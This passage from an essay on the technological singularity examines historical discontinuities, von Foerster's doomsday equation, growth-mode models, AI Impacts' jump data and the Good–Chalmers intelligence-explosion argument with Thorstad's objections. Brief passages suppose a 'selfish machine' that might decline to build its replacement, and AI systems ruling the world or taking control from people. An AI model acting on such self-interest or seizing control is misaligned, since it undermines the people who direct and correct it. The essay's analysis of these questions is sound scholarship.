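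"No longer human" is vague, and the philosopher David Roden offers a sharper test in *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013). He uses the term "Wide Human" for the whole network of interdependent people, languages, institutions and tools, including domestic animals and toothbrushes. Descendants of this network, whether born or built, become posthuman when technical changes allow them to function and reproduce outside it. An AI system that needs people to build, maintain and power it would not qualify. This disconnection could take longer than a human lifetime, and it does not require superintelligence. It need not end humanity, because the Wide Human could continue alongside the posthumans.

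### Four hard cases

"Discontinuity" should not fit every great upheaval equally well if it is to help define the singularity. We can test the term on three past events and one imaginary one.

Farming was a break in the growth curve, since Hanson counts it as one of the sudden switches to faster growth. It was sudden only relative to the immense span of hunting before it, and it took thousands of years to spread. It was also a break in prediction, because no forager could have foreseen cities, writing or taxes. Roden cites research suggesting that farming even changed human bodies, as dairy farming favoured genes that let adults digest milk. But he does not count the move to settled life as a disconnection, because no part of the human network came to function outside that network. The people who lost control were mainly foragers whose land the farmers took.

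The Industrial Revolution has a stronger claim to being a singularity. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that it was the singularity and that it was over by the end of 1918. Shalizi finds that the period meets all the usual criteria: technology grew exponentially but unpredictably, human life changed profoundly, and people embraced a fusion with machines. The economist Brad DeLong (2017) took up the idea and described two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010. DeLong writes that work today, even in the oldest professions, would be almost unrecognisable to our ancestors.

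In the 1980s, economic historians concluded that earlier estimates had exaggerated how sharply economic growth accelerated in late eighteenth-century Britain. One influential index had assumed that industries it did not cover grew as fast as cotton, but cotton grew exceptionally fast.

Control is harder to judge. Shalizi claims that the period created "vast, inhuman distributed systems" for processing information and controlling people, namely markets and modern bureaucracies. He thinks they treat human beings, including those who make them work, "like straw dogs". In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), the engineer Masoud Makrehchi takes the opposite view, that history contains no true singularities, only rapid "phase transitions" that new norms and institutions eventually made governable. For AI, he would see signs of a real break if harm grew faster than oversight, or if change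 overwhelmed labour markets, schools and the law within months.

Shalizi and Makrehchi disagree mainly about what should count as a break. Shalizi looks at how far life departed from what came before, while Makrehchi asks whether institutions could still govern it. By Makrehchi's standard, the factory laws of the nineteenth century are evidence against a singularity. Shalizi could reply that the legislators were by then part of a bureaucracy that nobody had designed as a whole. Even if he is right, people still made up these systems, so the change did not break human continuity.

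The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a harder case for Makrehchi, who lists the exchange of people, crops and diseases after 1492 among his governable transitions. He writes that it brought massive demographic shifts but evolving states and markets absorbed them. That may be true of Spain or the world economy, but it is not true of the Aztec state, which fell in August 1521, little more than two years after Hernán Cortés landed. Nothing the Aztecs knew could have prepared them for horses, steel swords and smallpox. They lost control of their affairs to people with technology they did not have, and a very large share of the population died.

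Yet humanity survived the conquest, and the Aztecs still have descendants in Mexico, many of whom speak Nahuatl, the Aztec language. The break also differed among the peoples of Mexico. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought beside the Spanish and won.

An asteroid that killed everyone would be the most complete break. Output, population and every other human measure would fall to zero, and nobody would be left to carry history on. Human control would end without passing to anyone else. The event might still be predictable, since astronomers could calculate the date of impact and foresee that human affairs would end with it.

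| Event | Measured curve | Prediction | Control | Persons | Who carries history on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Broken, but slowly | Broken | Broken for displaced foragers | Intact | Humans |
| Industrial Revolution | Broken, by a disputed amount | Broken | Disputed | Intact | Humans |
| Spanish conquest, for the Aztecs | Broken: population collapses | Broken | Broken | Broken for the many who died | Humans |
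| Asteroid that kills everyone | Broken: falls to zero | Can stay intact | Broken | Broken for everyone | Nobody |

### Which definitions exclude the four cases

Neither size nor speed distinguishes the singularity from other breaks. The asteroid would be a bigger break than most imagined singularities, and the conquest took less time than the decades Eden allows for the singularity.

The Industrial Revolution still meets a definition that requires both acceleration and discontinuity, since output grew at a rising rate and history took a new course. Eden and colleagues allowed for this when they asked their contributors whether it was meaningful to speak of multiple singularities. Requiring that technology cause the break would exclude the asteroid, but a nuclear war that killed everyone would still qualify. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* lists "outcomes that are practically impossible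 to foresee" as one of four required elements. That condition excludes an asteroid whose path astronomers have calculated, but not the conquest of Mexico, whose outcome was practically impossible for the Aztecs to foresee.

Eden's 2016 definition excludes all four cases, but it would still exclude them without the word "discontinuity", because none of them involves superintelligence. Cortés had weapons that the Aztecs lacked and resistance to diseases that killed them, but he did not have a mind far beyond the human range. "Discontinuity" instead rules out a future in which superintelligence arrives and human affairs go on much as before. To apply the word, though, one has to know which break is meant. Suppose that a superintelligence obeys its owners and the economy keeps to its trend, but nobody can foresee the following year's inventions. Eden's definition does not settle whether this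 loss of predictability counts as a discontinuity when people remain in control.

Thorstad excludes the four cases by choosing machine intelligence as the quantity that grows. This choice also excludes a singularity of enhanced humans, which Eden wanted to keep. If Thorstad's three-part structure used economic output instead, the Industrial Revolution would be a candidate again.

The origin of our species is a closer parallel than any of the four cases. Vinge used the rise of humankind as his analogy for the singularity, and Eden quotes Sandberg's remark that a tiny gain in problem-solving and coordination "left the other apes in the dust". For chimpanzees, more intelligent minds appeared, changed the world in ways no ape could foresee and took control of the forest. But this was a break in the history of apes, and human history began with it.

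Of the kinds of break discussed here, only Roden's disconnection is absent from all four cases. No descendants left the human network in the time of the first farmers, the factory owners or the conquistadors, and the asteroid would leave no descendants at all. But disconnection and the singularity are different events. A fairly stupid machine would count as posthuman on Roden's test if it could survive and copy itself in the wild. A superintelligence that ruled the world but needed human engineers to run its power stations would fail that test, although Vinge would surely say that the human era had ended.

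## Breaks in a measured curve: infinite growth, changes of growth rate, and jumps above trend

A break in a measured curve is the easiest of the five kinds of break to check, because anyone with the figures can compare them with the earlier trend. Researchers have searched the historical record for growth towards infinity, changes of growth rate and sudden jumps. In 1960, three of them published 13 November 2026 as the date when growth would become infinite.

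### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, while in hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with size. Two towns of 1,000 people, for example, might both start out growing at 1% a year. If the first town keeps that rate, it doubles about every 70 years and has about 2,700 people after a century. If the second town's rate is proportional to its population, the town is growing at 10% a year when it reaches 10,000 people, after 90 years, and at 100% when it reaches 100,000, nine years later. The formula for its population reaches infinity after exactly 100 years.

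At first the towns look much alike. After 20 years they have 1,221 and 1,250 people, a difference that a careless census could miss.

On a graph with a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line and hyperbolic growth curves upwards. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, recommends plotting one divided by the population. Hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line that falls to zero on the date when the formula reaches infinity. For the faster town, this quantity falls from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000 in the first 50 years and to zero in the next 50.

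### The doomsday equation of 1960

In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot argued that the human population was growing hyperbolically.

Population models usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food until their number levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might differ because they can communicate and form coalitions. If everyone cooperated closely enough, humanity would resemble a single player in a game against nature, and each additional person could make that player stronger. The growth rate would then rise with the population instead of falling.

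They wrote the growth rate as a constant times N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a number estimated from the data. The resulting curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which they called "doomsday". If k equals 1, the growth rate is proportional to the population, as in the faster town.

To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out those that seemed merely to copy others. The best fit had k = 0.990 and put doomsday at 2026.87, with an error of 5.5 years either way:

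N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In 1960, 66.87 years are left. Raised to the power 0.99, that is about 64.1, so the formula gives 2.8 billion people. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, which is small for data that reach back to the Roman Empire.

The doubling time also follows from the formula. Let T be the number of years left until 2026.87. The population doubles when T^0.99 halves, which happens when T shrinks to 2^(−1/0.99), or 0.497, of its earlier value. The doubling time is therefore 0.503 × T, about half the time left. The paper gives 0.445 × T, which does not follow from its equations. Starting from 1960, the population would double in 30 years by the paper's figure, but in almost 34 years by the formula.

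| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Doubling time by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3.0 | 34 years |
| 1990 | 5.0 | about 5.3 | 19 years |
| 2020 | 27 | nearly 8 | 3.5 years |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 1.9 years |

Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, using the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their formula fits two thousand years of data but can give absurd results outside that period. When they ran it backwards for fun, it put the first human being, a lone "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began.

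The fitted date falls in mid-November, and the exact day, 13 November, was a joke about von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that an error of five and a half years makes any particular day meaningless.

It is harder to say how much of the rest was a joke. The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that the three had first planned to have humanity "choke" to death. In print they wrote that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death", which MacEachern finds clearer and funnier. Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never publicly admitted to joking. He wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science*, then learned just before publication that the letter was itself a joke.

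The paper's serious proposal was a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population that would hold the total steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to persuade people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

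### How the fit failed

The date has now passed. The world had about 8.3 billion people in October 2026, as DeGeurin (2026) reported in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The formula's margin of error runs until 2032, but even with doomsday moved to that year and the rest of the formula unchanged, it would predict about 33 billion people by now.

The percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s, soon after the paper appeared, and the birth rate is now about half its 1960 level, according to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026). Hyperbolic growth needs a rate that keeps rising, so the mechanism had already failed, but it took decades for this to become visible in the population totals. At its peak of about 2% a year, growth was faster than the formula required, which kept the population slightly ahead of the curve. Umpleby's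 1987 contribution to *Science*, included in his list of follow-up papers, *Papers on World Population*, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

Von Foerster and colleagues were right that technology would keep up with population growth, but, as Cohen told Gibbs, they mistakenly left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. Larger and richer societies kept inventing things, but parents stopped using the gains to raise bigger families. The curve measured only population, which no longer tracked technological ability.

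Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found roughly exponential growth until 3000 BCE, somewhat faster growth until about 1700, and growth that fits a hyperbola well only from 1700 to 2000. That hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030, close to the 1960 result, though the fit covers three centuries instead of twenty. He attributes the start of hyperbolic growth to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. After 2000 the data depart from the hyperbola.

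The date is less certain than this agreement suggests. Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the year the curve reaches infinity, using data up to 2000. They could fit all three by adjusting the exponent slightly, between 0.88 and 1.14.

In Yakovenko's own forecast, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines instead of becoming infinite. The United Nations figure that DeGeurin cites, 8.3 billion, is already higher than that peak. This does not quite refute the forecast, because Yakovenko fitted World Bank counts, which run slightly lower, but it leaves very little room for growth in the four years before the predicted peak.

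### Hanson's growth modes

A curve can also break through a change of growth rate, which bends the line on a logarithmic graph without any jump in size.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described all of human history this way. He measured world product, the total value of goods and services, because wealth has lately grown much faster than population. He then looked for a combination of exponential curves that would fit two million years of estimates, and preferred one with three curves.

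| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In this model a new mode starts small inside the old economy and grows at its own faster rate until it dominates. Farming populations, for instance, grew for several thousand years before farming produced most of the world's output. The switch can be sharp or gradual, depending on one number in the model. Hanson found that the switch to farming was sharp, since farming competed with hunting for land and labour. He found that the switch to industry was gradual, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farms.

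If Hanson is right, people could foresee a change of growth mode by looking for small activities that already grow at the new rate. He suggested science as an example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. By the late twentieth century, the economy was also doubling about every 15 years.

Hanson also fitted a hyperbola to the same figures. It reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, against less than 2% for the exponential modes. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the exponential model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. The early figures are also weak evidence about output, because Brad DeLong had calculated them from population estimates. For most of history, then, Hanson was in effect fitting the population curve again.

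Holden Karnofsky thinks it is undisputed that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before. In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he says that either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode could explain this. If growth accelerates continuously, it should keep speeding up as the economy gets bigger, but if it comes in separate modes, it could stay steady for a long time and then change when something new arrives.

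Hanson then estimated how fast the next mode would grow. Each mode had grown roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, and if the next did the same, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A later version of Hanson's abstract gives days instead of weeks and adds that the evidence suggests this only weakly. The evidence is indeed weak, because the estimate rests on three ratios, one of which compares the growth of the hunting economy with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years.

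Recent growth gives another reason for doubt. In the preferred model, the farming and industrial modes were equally large in 2020, which implies growth halfway between their rates, or about 5.5% a year. The world economy has actually grown at around 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. So far it has not moved towards industry's supposed doubling time of six years.

### Economic tests for a coming acceleration

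The Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to detect such a change in advance. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether rapid progress in computing would make economic growth accelerate sharply. The answer depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, above all human labour. If they can do so easily, the owners of capital should receive a growing share of national income, and computing should make up a growing share of all capital. If they can't, the slow parts of the economy hold back the fast ones, however cheap computing becomes. Nordhaus compared such predictions with economic data, found that most failed, and concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about the economy of 2026, after the arrival of generative AI.

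Other economists have asked what would follow if machines could replace labour, including Tom Davidson in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report for the grant-making foundation Coefficient Giving. The growth rate has been roughly constant since 1900, but Davidson finds that standard models typically predict explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year, once capital substitutes very well for workers. More capital produces more output, which pays for more capital, and the supply of human workers no longer limits the process. He also argues that someone who trusts none of these models should still give such growth some probability, because growth has sped up so much over history.

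*The limits to explosive growth*, from the American think tank FAI, objects that these models depend on a "knife edge". Suppose the amount of new capital each year is proportional to K^α, where K is the existing stock. If α is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is slightly below 1, each new machine adds a little less than the last and the growth rate falls. If it is slightly above 1, growth is hyperbolic and the formula reaches infinity. FAI considers diminishing returns nearly fundamental to economics, so it regards the explosive forecasts as a trivial result of assuming that returns don't diminish.

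When α is above 1, its size determines how soon the economy reaches infinity. An economy that starts at 3% growth gets there in 33 years with α = 2. With α = 1.1 it takes 333 years, and nobody alive today would see anything that looked like an explosion. Proof that returns are increasing would therefore not be enough to show that a singularity is near.

David Roodman, who wrote about the same long history for Open Philanthropy, warns against reading too much into a century without acceleration. Earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. Roodman thinks this one might be different but that nobody can be sure. Feedback from AI systems that do AI research is one reason to expect another burst.

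### Jumps above trend

A jump takes a curve to a new level at once, whatever happens to its growth rate afterwards. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures jumps in years of earlier progress. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the size of the jump is 95 years.

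AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends across about 21 areas of technology, from ship size to chess programs. The researchers counted a jump if it equaled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and called it large if it equaled at least a hundred. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to lie plainly outside it. They found 88 jumps from 63 events, since one event can affect several trends. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes them.

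| Event | What jumped | Years of progress gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | about 400 |
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
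| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. AI Impacts warns that this is a loose upper limit for technology in general, because its researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a different sample, in which 12 of 50 technologies had a big discontinuity. If a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and the essay says even this is probably too high. Large jumps do happen, but a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect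 one in a particular technology.

Nuclear weapons illustrate one reason a technology can jump above its trend. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a new source of energy, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so bombs could not move gradually from chemical to nuclear energy.

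The transatlantic flight looks just as abrupt in the table but came from steady progress. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the ocean until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. The first flight to do so added years of improvement in speed to the record all at once. Grace argues that someone who followed rockets in the 1950s could have predicted the jump from missiles in the same way, because a rocket that can cross the Atlantic has to be very fast.

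Whether the *Great Eastern* was a jump above trend depends on the trend one assumes. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was some 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But the largest ships of the Royal Navy had been growing along something close to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep growing along that curve. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

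### A new record on an AI index

The same arithmetic works for current AI. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI systems into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, up from the previous best of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 5-point gain equals 5/14 of a year's progress, or about four months.

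AI Impacts would also subtract the time since the previous record. GPT-6 Astra was already in use in September, which leaves roughly two months. A ten-year jump would have required a rise of at least 140 points in one step, from 169 to 309. The new model was ahead of the trend, but the curve did not break in AI Impacts' sense.

This calculation has a weakness, because the trend is only about two years old. AI Impacts had the same difficulty with AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the boom in neural networks in 2012. It found that AlexNet did not jump ten years ahead of the trend, but that trend came from only two years of earlier competition results. When a field has recently sped up, a large advance can look ordinary compared with the trend of the last two years, even if it is far above the trend of the last twenty.

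### What a curve can and cannot show

A smooth curve can pass through an important event. AI Impacts found that the rating of the best chess program made no jump equal to ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018, yet in that period computers went from losing to the world champion to beating every human player. Human level was not a special point on the rating scale. If machine intelligence in general rose as smoothly, its graph would not show when people could no longer compete or when they lost control.

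A curve can also jump without much consequence. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the highest earlier shot that AI Impacts knew of had reached about one mile, but it did little military damage. An invention can transform one measure while barely affecting another. Penicillin cured syphilis, but American deaths from the disease show no sudden drop equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons had thousands of times as much explosive power per pound as earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they had more per dollar.

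Anyone who infers a break in history from a break in a curve therefore has to explain why the chosen quantity matters. Kurzweil's admirers cannot establish a singularity by extending a smooth graph, nor does its smoothness allow his critics to refute a warning about machines.

Curves are more useful for showing how long a trend can last than for showing what will end it. The hyperbola in von Foerster's 1960 paper on world population reaches infinity in 2026, so population growth had to depart from it before then. The growth rate did begin to fall within the decade, but the equation did not show whether hunger, governments or parents' decisions would cause the change.

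## The argument for an intelligence explosion

A growth curve cannot explain why progress would speed up, so the case for an intelligence explosion needs a mechanism. I. J. Good supplied one, and Hawking's warning about AI relies on it. In brief, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, which outdoes people at all intellectual work, can design better machines than they can.
2. Those machines can design better ones still.
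3. So an intelligence explosion follows.

There seems to be a gap between steps 1 and 2, because a machine could design better machines than people can without designing one better than itself. Chalmers closes the gap by pointing out that if people built the first machine, it is one of the machines people can design, so any machine better than those must also be better than the first. The same reasoning applies to each later generation, provided that a more intelligent machine is always a better designer.

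The argument also assumes that machines able to design better machines will do so. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that an "explosion" would "clearly occur" once people put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. Good (1962) later noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

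### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned the argument into three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. So there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

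"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" within decades.

Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to imitate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers, such as Hubert Dreyfus, deny that the mind works by following programmed rules. Chalmers replies that the premise requires only some kind of artificial system, which need not follow such rules.

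The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Without one, people might build a machine that matched them but be unable to build a more intelligent one. Sexual reproduction, for example, reliably produces human-level minds, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same problem, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Ordinary programming and machine learning look extendible. The premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010, because today's leading systems come from machine learning and developers have repeatedly made them more capable with better training methods and more computing power.

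The third premise depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement levels off at about 21%.

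Chalmers recognised that "a hundred times as intelligent" may not mean anything. On a logarithmic scale, for instance, the same machines would show a much smaller rise. He therefore offered a version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence. It needs one capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, and some link between that capacity and others that people care about. In principle, the process could begin with a system well below human level overall, as long as it was good enough at improving systems like itself.

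### What counts as a defeater

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational. People might not want smarter machines, or might forbid the research, and AI+ systems might refuse to build their successors, as Good's selfish machine would.

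Chalmers deliberately defined "defeater" narrowly. If the term covered anything that prevented superintelligence, he would have argued only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Diminishing returns, for instance, are not a defeater, so if they prevent superintelligence, the third premise is false.

Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agreed that disinclination was the most likely, though not very likely. When Chalmers discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they concluded that the American government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Reluctance among the machines might not last either, and the reluctance of later ones would matter less if the first AI+ strongly valued creating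 better successors.

### A feedback equation

A simple equation shows what the third premise requires:

dA/dt = A^p

Here A is both the capability of AI systems and the research effort that goes into improving them. Using one letter for both assumes that AI systems do all the research and that their research effort grows in proportion to their capability. The number p determines how much progress speeds up as A rises.

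Suppose that A starts at 1. When p is 1, the solution is A = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. For any other p, the solution is A = (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1 − p)). At time 4, A is 1.8^5, or about 19, for p = 0.8, and 0.2^(−5), or 3,125, for p = 1.2.

| Time | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
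| 4.9 | 30 | 134 | 312,500,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The dispute over the intelligence explosion is largely about p. Since the three columns start close together, early data reveal little about it.

The value of p reflects how much more research each doubling of capability takes than the last. Research effort doubles whenever capability does, so if the next doubling takes twice as much research, it takes the same amount of time, and growth is exponential (p = 1). If it takes 1.74 times as much, doublings speed up, and p is 1.2. If it takes 2.3 times as much, they slow down, and p is 0.8. Even then, capability grows a thousandfold by time 15. A value of p below 1 can delay superintelligence for a long time, but the equation alone doesn't rule it out.

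The equation leaves out every physical limit. It also treats p as fixed, although p could be 1.2 for a while and then fall.

### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow.

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. Defenders of the singularity predict very fast growth that continues until machines are far beyond people, and he thinks such an unlikely claim needs very strong evidence. His example is a model from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, machine intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, doubles roughly nine more times to reach a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

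Thorstad finds the evidence for such growth thin. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by arguing that a fairly small advantage in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while an average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Bostrom's examples have a similar weakness. Training a system on the whole Library of Congress might well improve it, but that is no reason to expect improvement to continue across many orders of magnitude.

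The objection is strong against Bostrom's timescale of eighteen months but weaker against Chalmers, who allows decades. If superintelligence means a hundred times the human level, machines that start at the human level can reach it in thirty years by growing at a fast but constant rate of about 17% a year.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody replaces the fish. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. To keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, the computer industry had to make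 up for an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so machines would face it too.

But an explosion can happen even as ideas get harder to find, provided each doubling of capability takes less than twice as much research as the one before. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law produced about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. The research needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold over that period, or about 14% per doubling, far below the 100% at which growth would stop accelerating. If chips had done their own research, and had become better at it in proportion to their number of transistors, progress would have exploded despite the falling productivity that Thorstad describes.

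Chips did not do that, and drug research got harder much faster relative to its results. The comparison shows only that rising difficulty alone does not determine whether an intelligence explosion would happen. That depends on how quickly difficulty rises compared with the ability of the researchers.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If engineers cut nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time to almost nothing but cannot speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes only about ten times as fast. Thorstad expects similar obstacles in AI research, since better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can quickly make all of them thousands of times more efficient.

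A tenfold acceleration would still be enormous, because it would fit a decade of progress into a year. People can also move their effort to whatever is holding them up. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, examined a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the output of both. An eightfold rise in code does not fit such fixed proportions, and in every model Kwa tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

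The inference assumes that a line of code is as useful as before, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Code that is easier to produce may let a team test more ideas without raising the share that succeed. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it, to help find the parts that are hard to automate.

The fourth objection is physical limits. Thorstad points out that the best circuits have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them closer creates too much heat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Moore's law is therefore ending, if it has not ended already.

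Hutter accepts that such limits exist but argues that today's computers are extremely far from them. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence. These arguments rebut the claim that physics forbids superintelligence. They are weaker against Thorstad's point that working around each constraint takes time, which matters a great deal to someone who predicts an explosion within months.

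### Whether capability keeps up with its inputs

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and models of oil reservoirs. In each, computing power rose exponentially, but performance rose only linearly. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, and Thorstad thinks few people would accept that they did.

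The choice of scale matters here, as it did for Chalmers. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should outscore them by about ten to one, and a player rated 800 points above by about a hundred to one. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in that ratio. For p, however, the relevant quantity is how much useful AI research a more capable system can do, which neither scale measures. Thorstad is right that defenders of the explosion need to provide such a measure. Researchers have recently tried to do so by testing how well AI systems do research.

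### An explosion in software alone

Several of Thorstad's objections concern hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, examines whether an explosion could happen without new chips, through better algorithms and training data alone. In it, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine AI systems taking over all the research at a laboratory with a fixed stock of computers. Better software would let the same computers do more research, which would lead to better software.

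The result depends on a number called r, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If research effort rises in step with software, p = 2 − 1/r. The column for p = 1.2 corresponds to r = 1.25, and the column for p = 0.8 to r = 0.83, so a modest difference in r separates a steady slowdown from an explosion.

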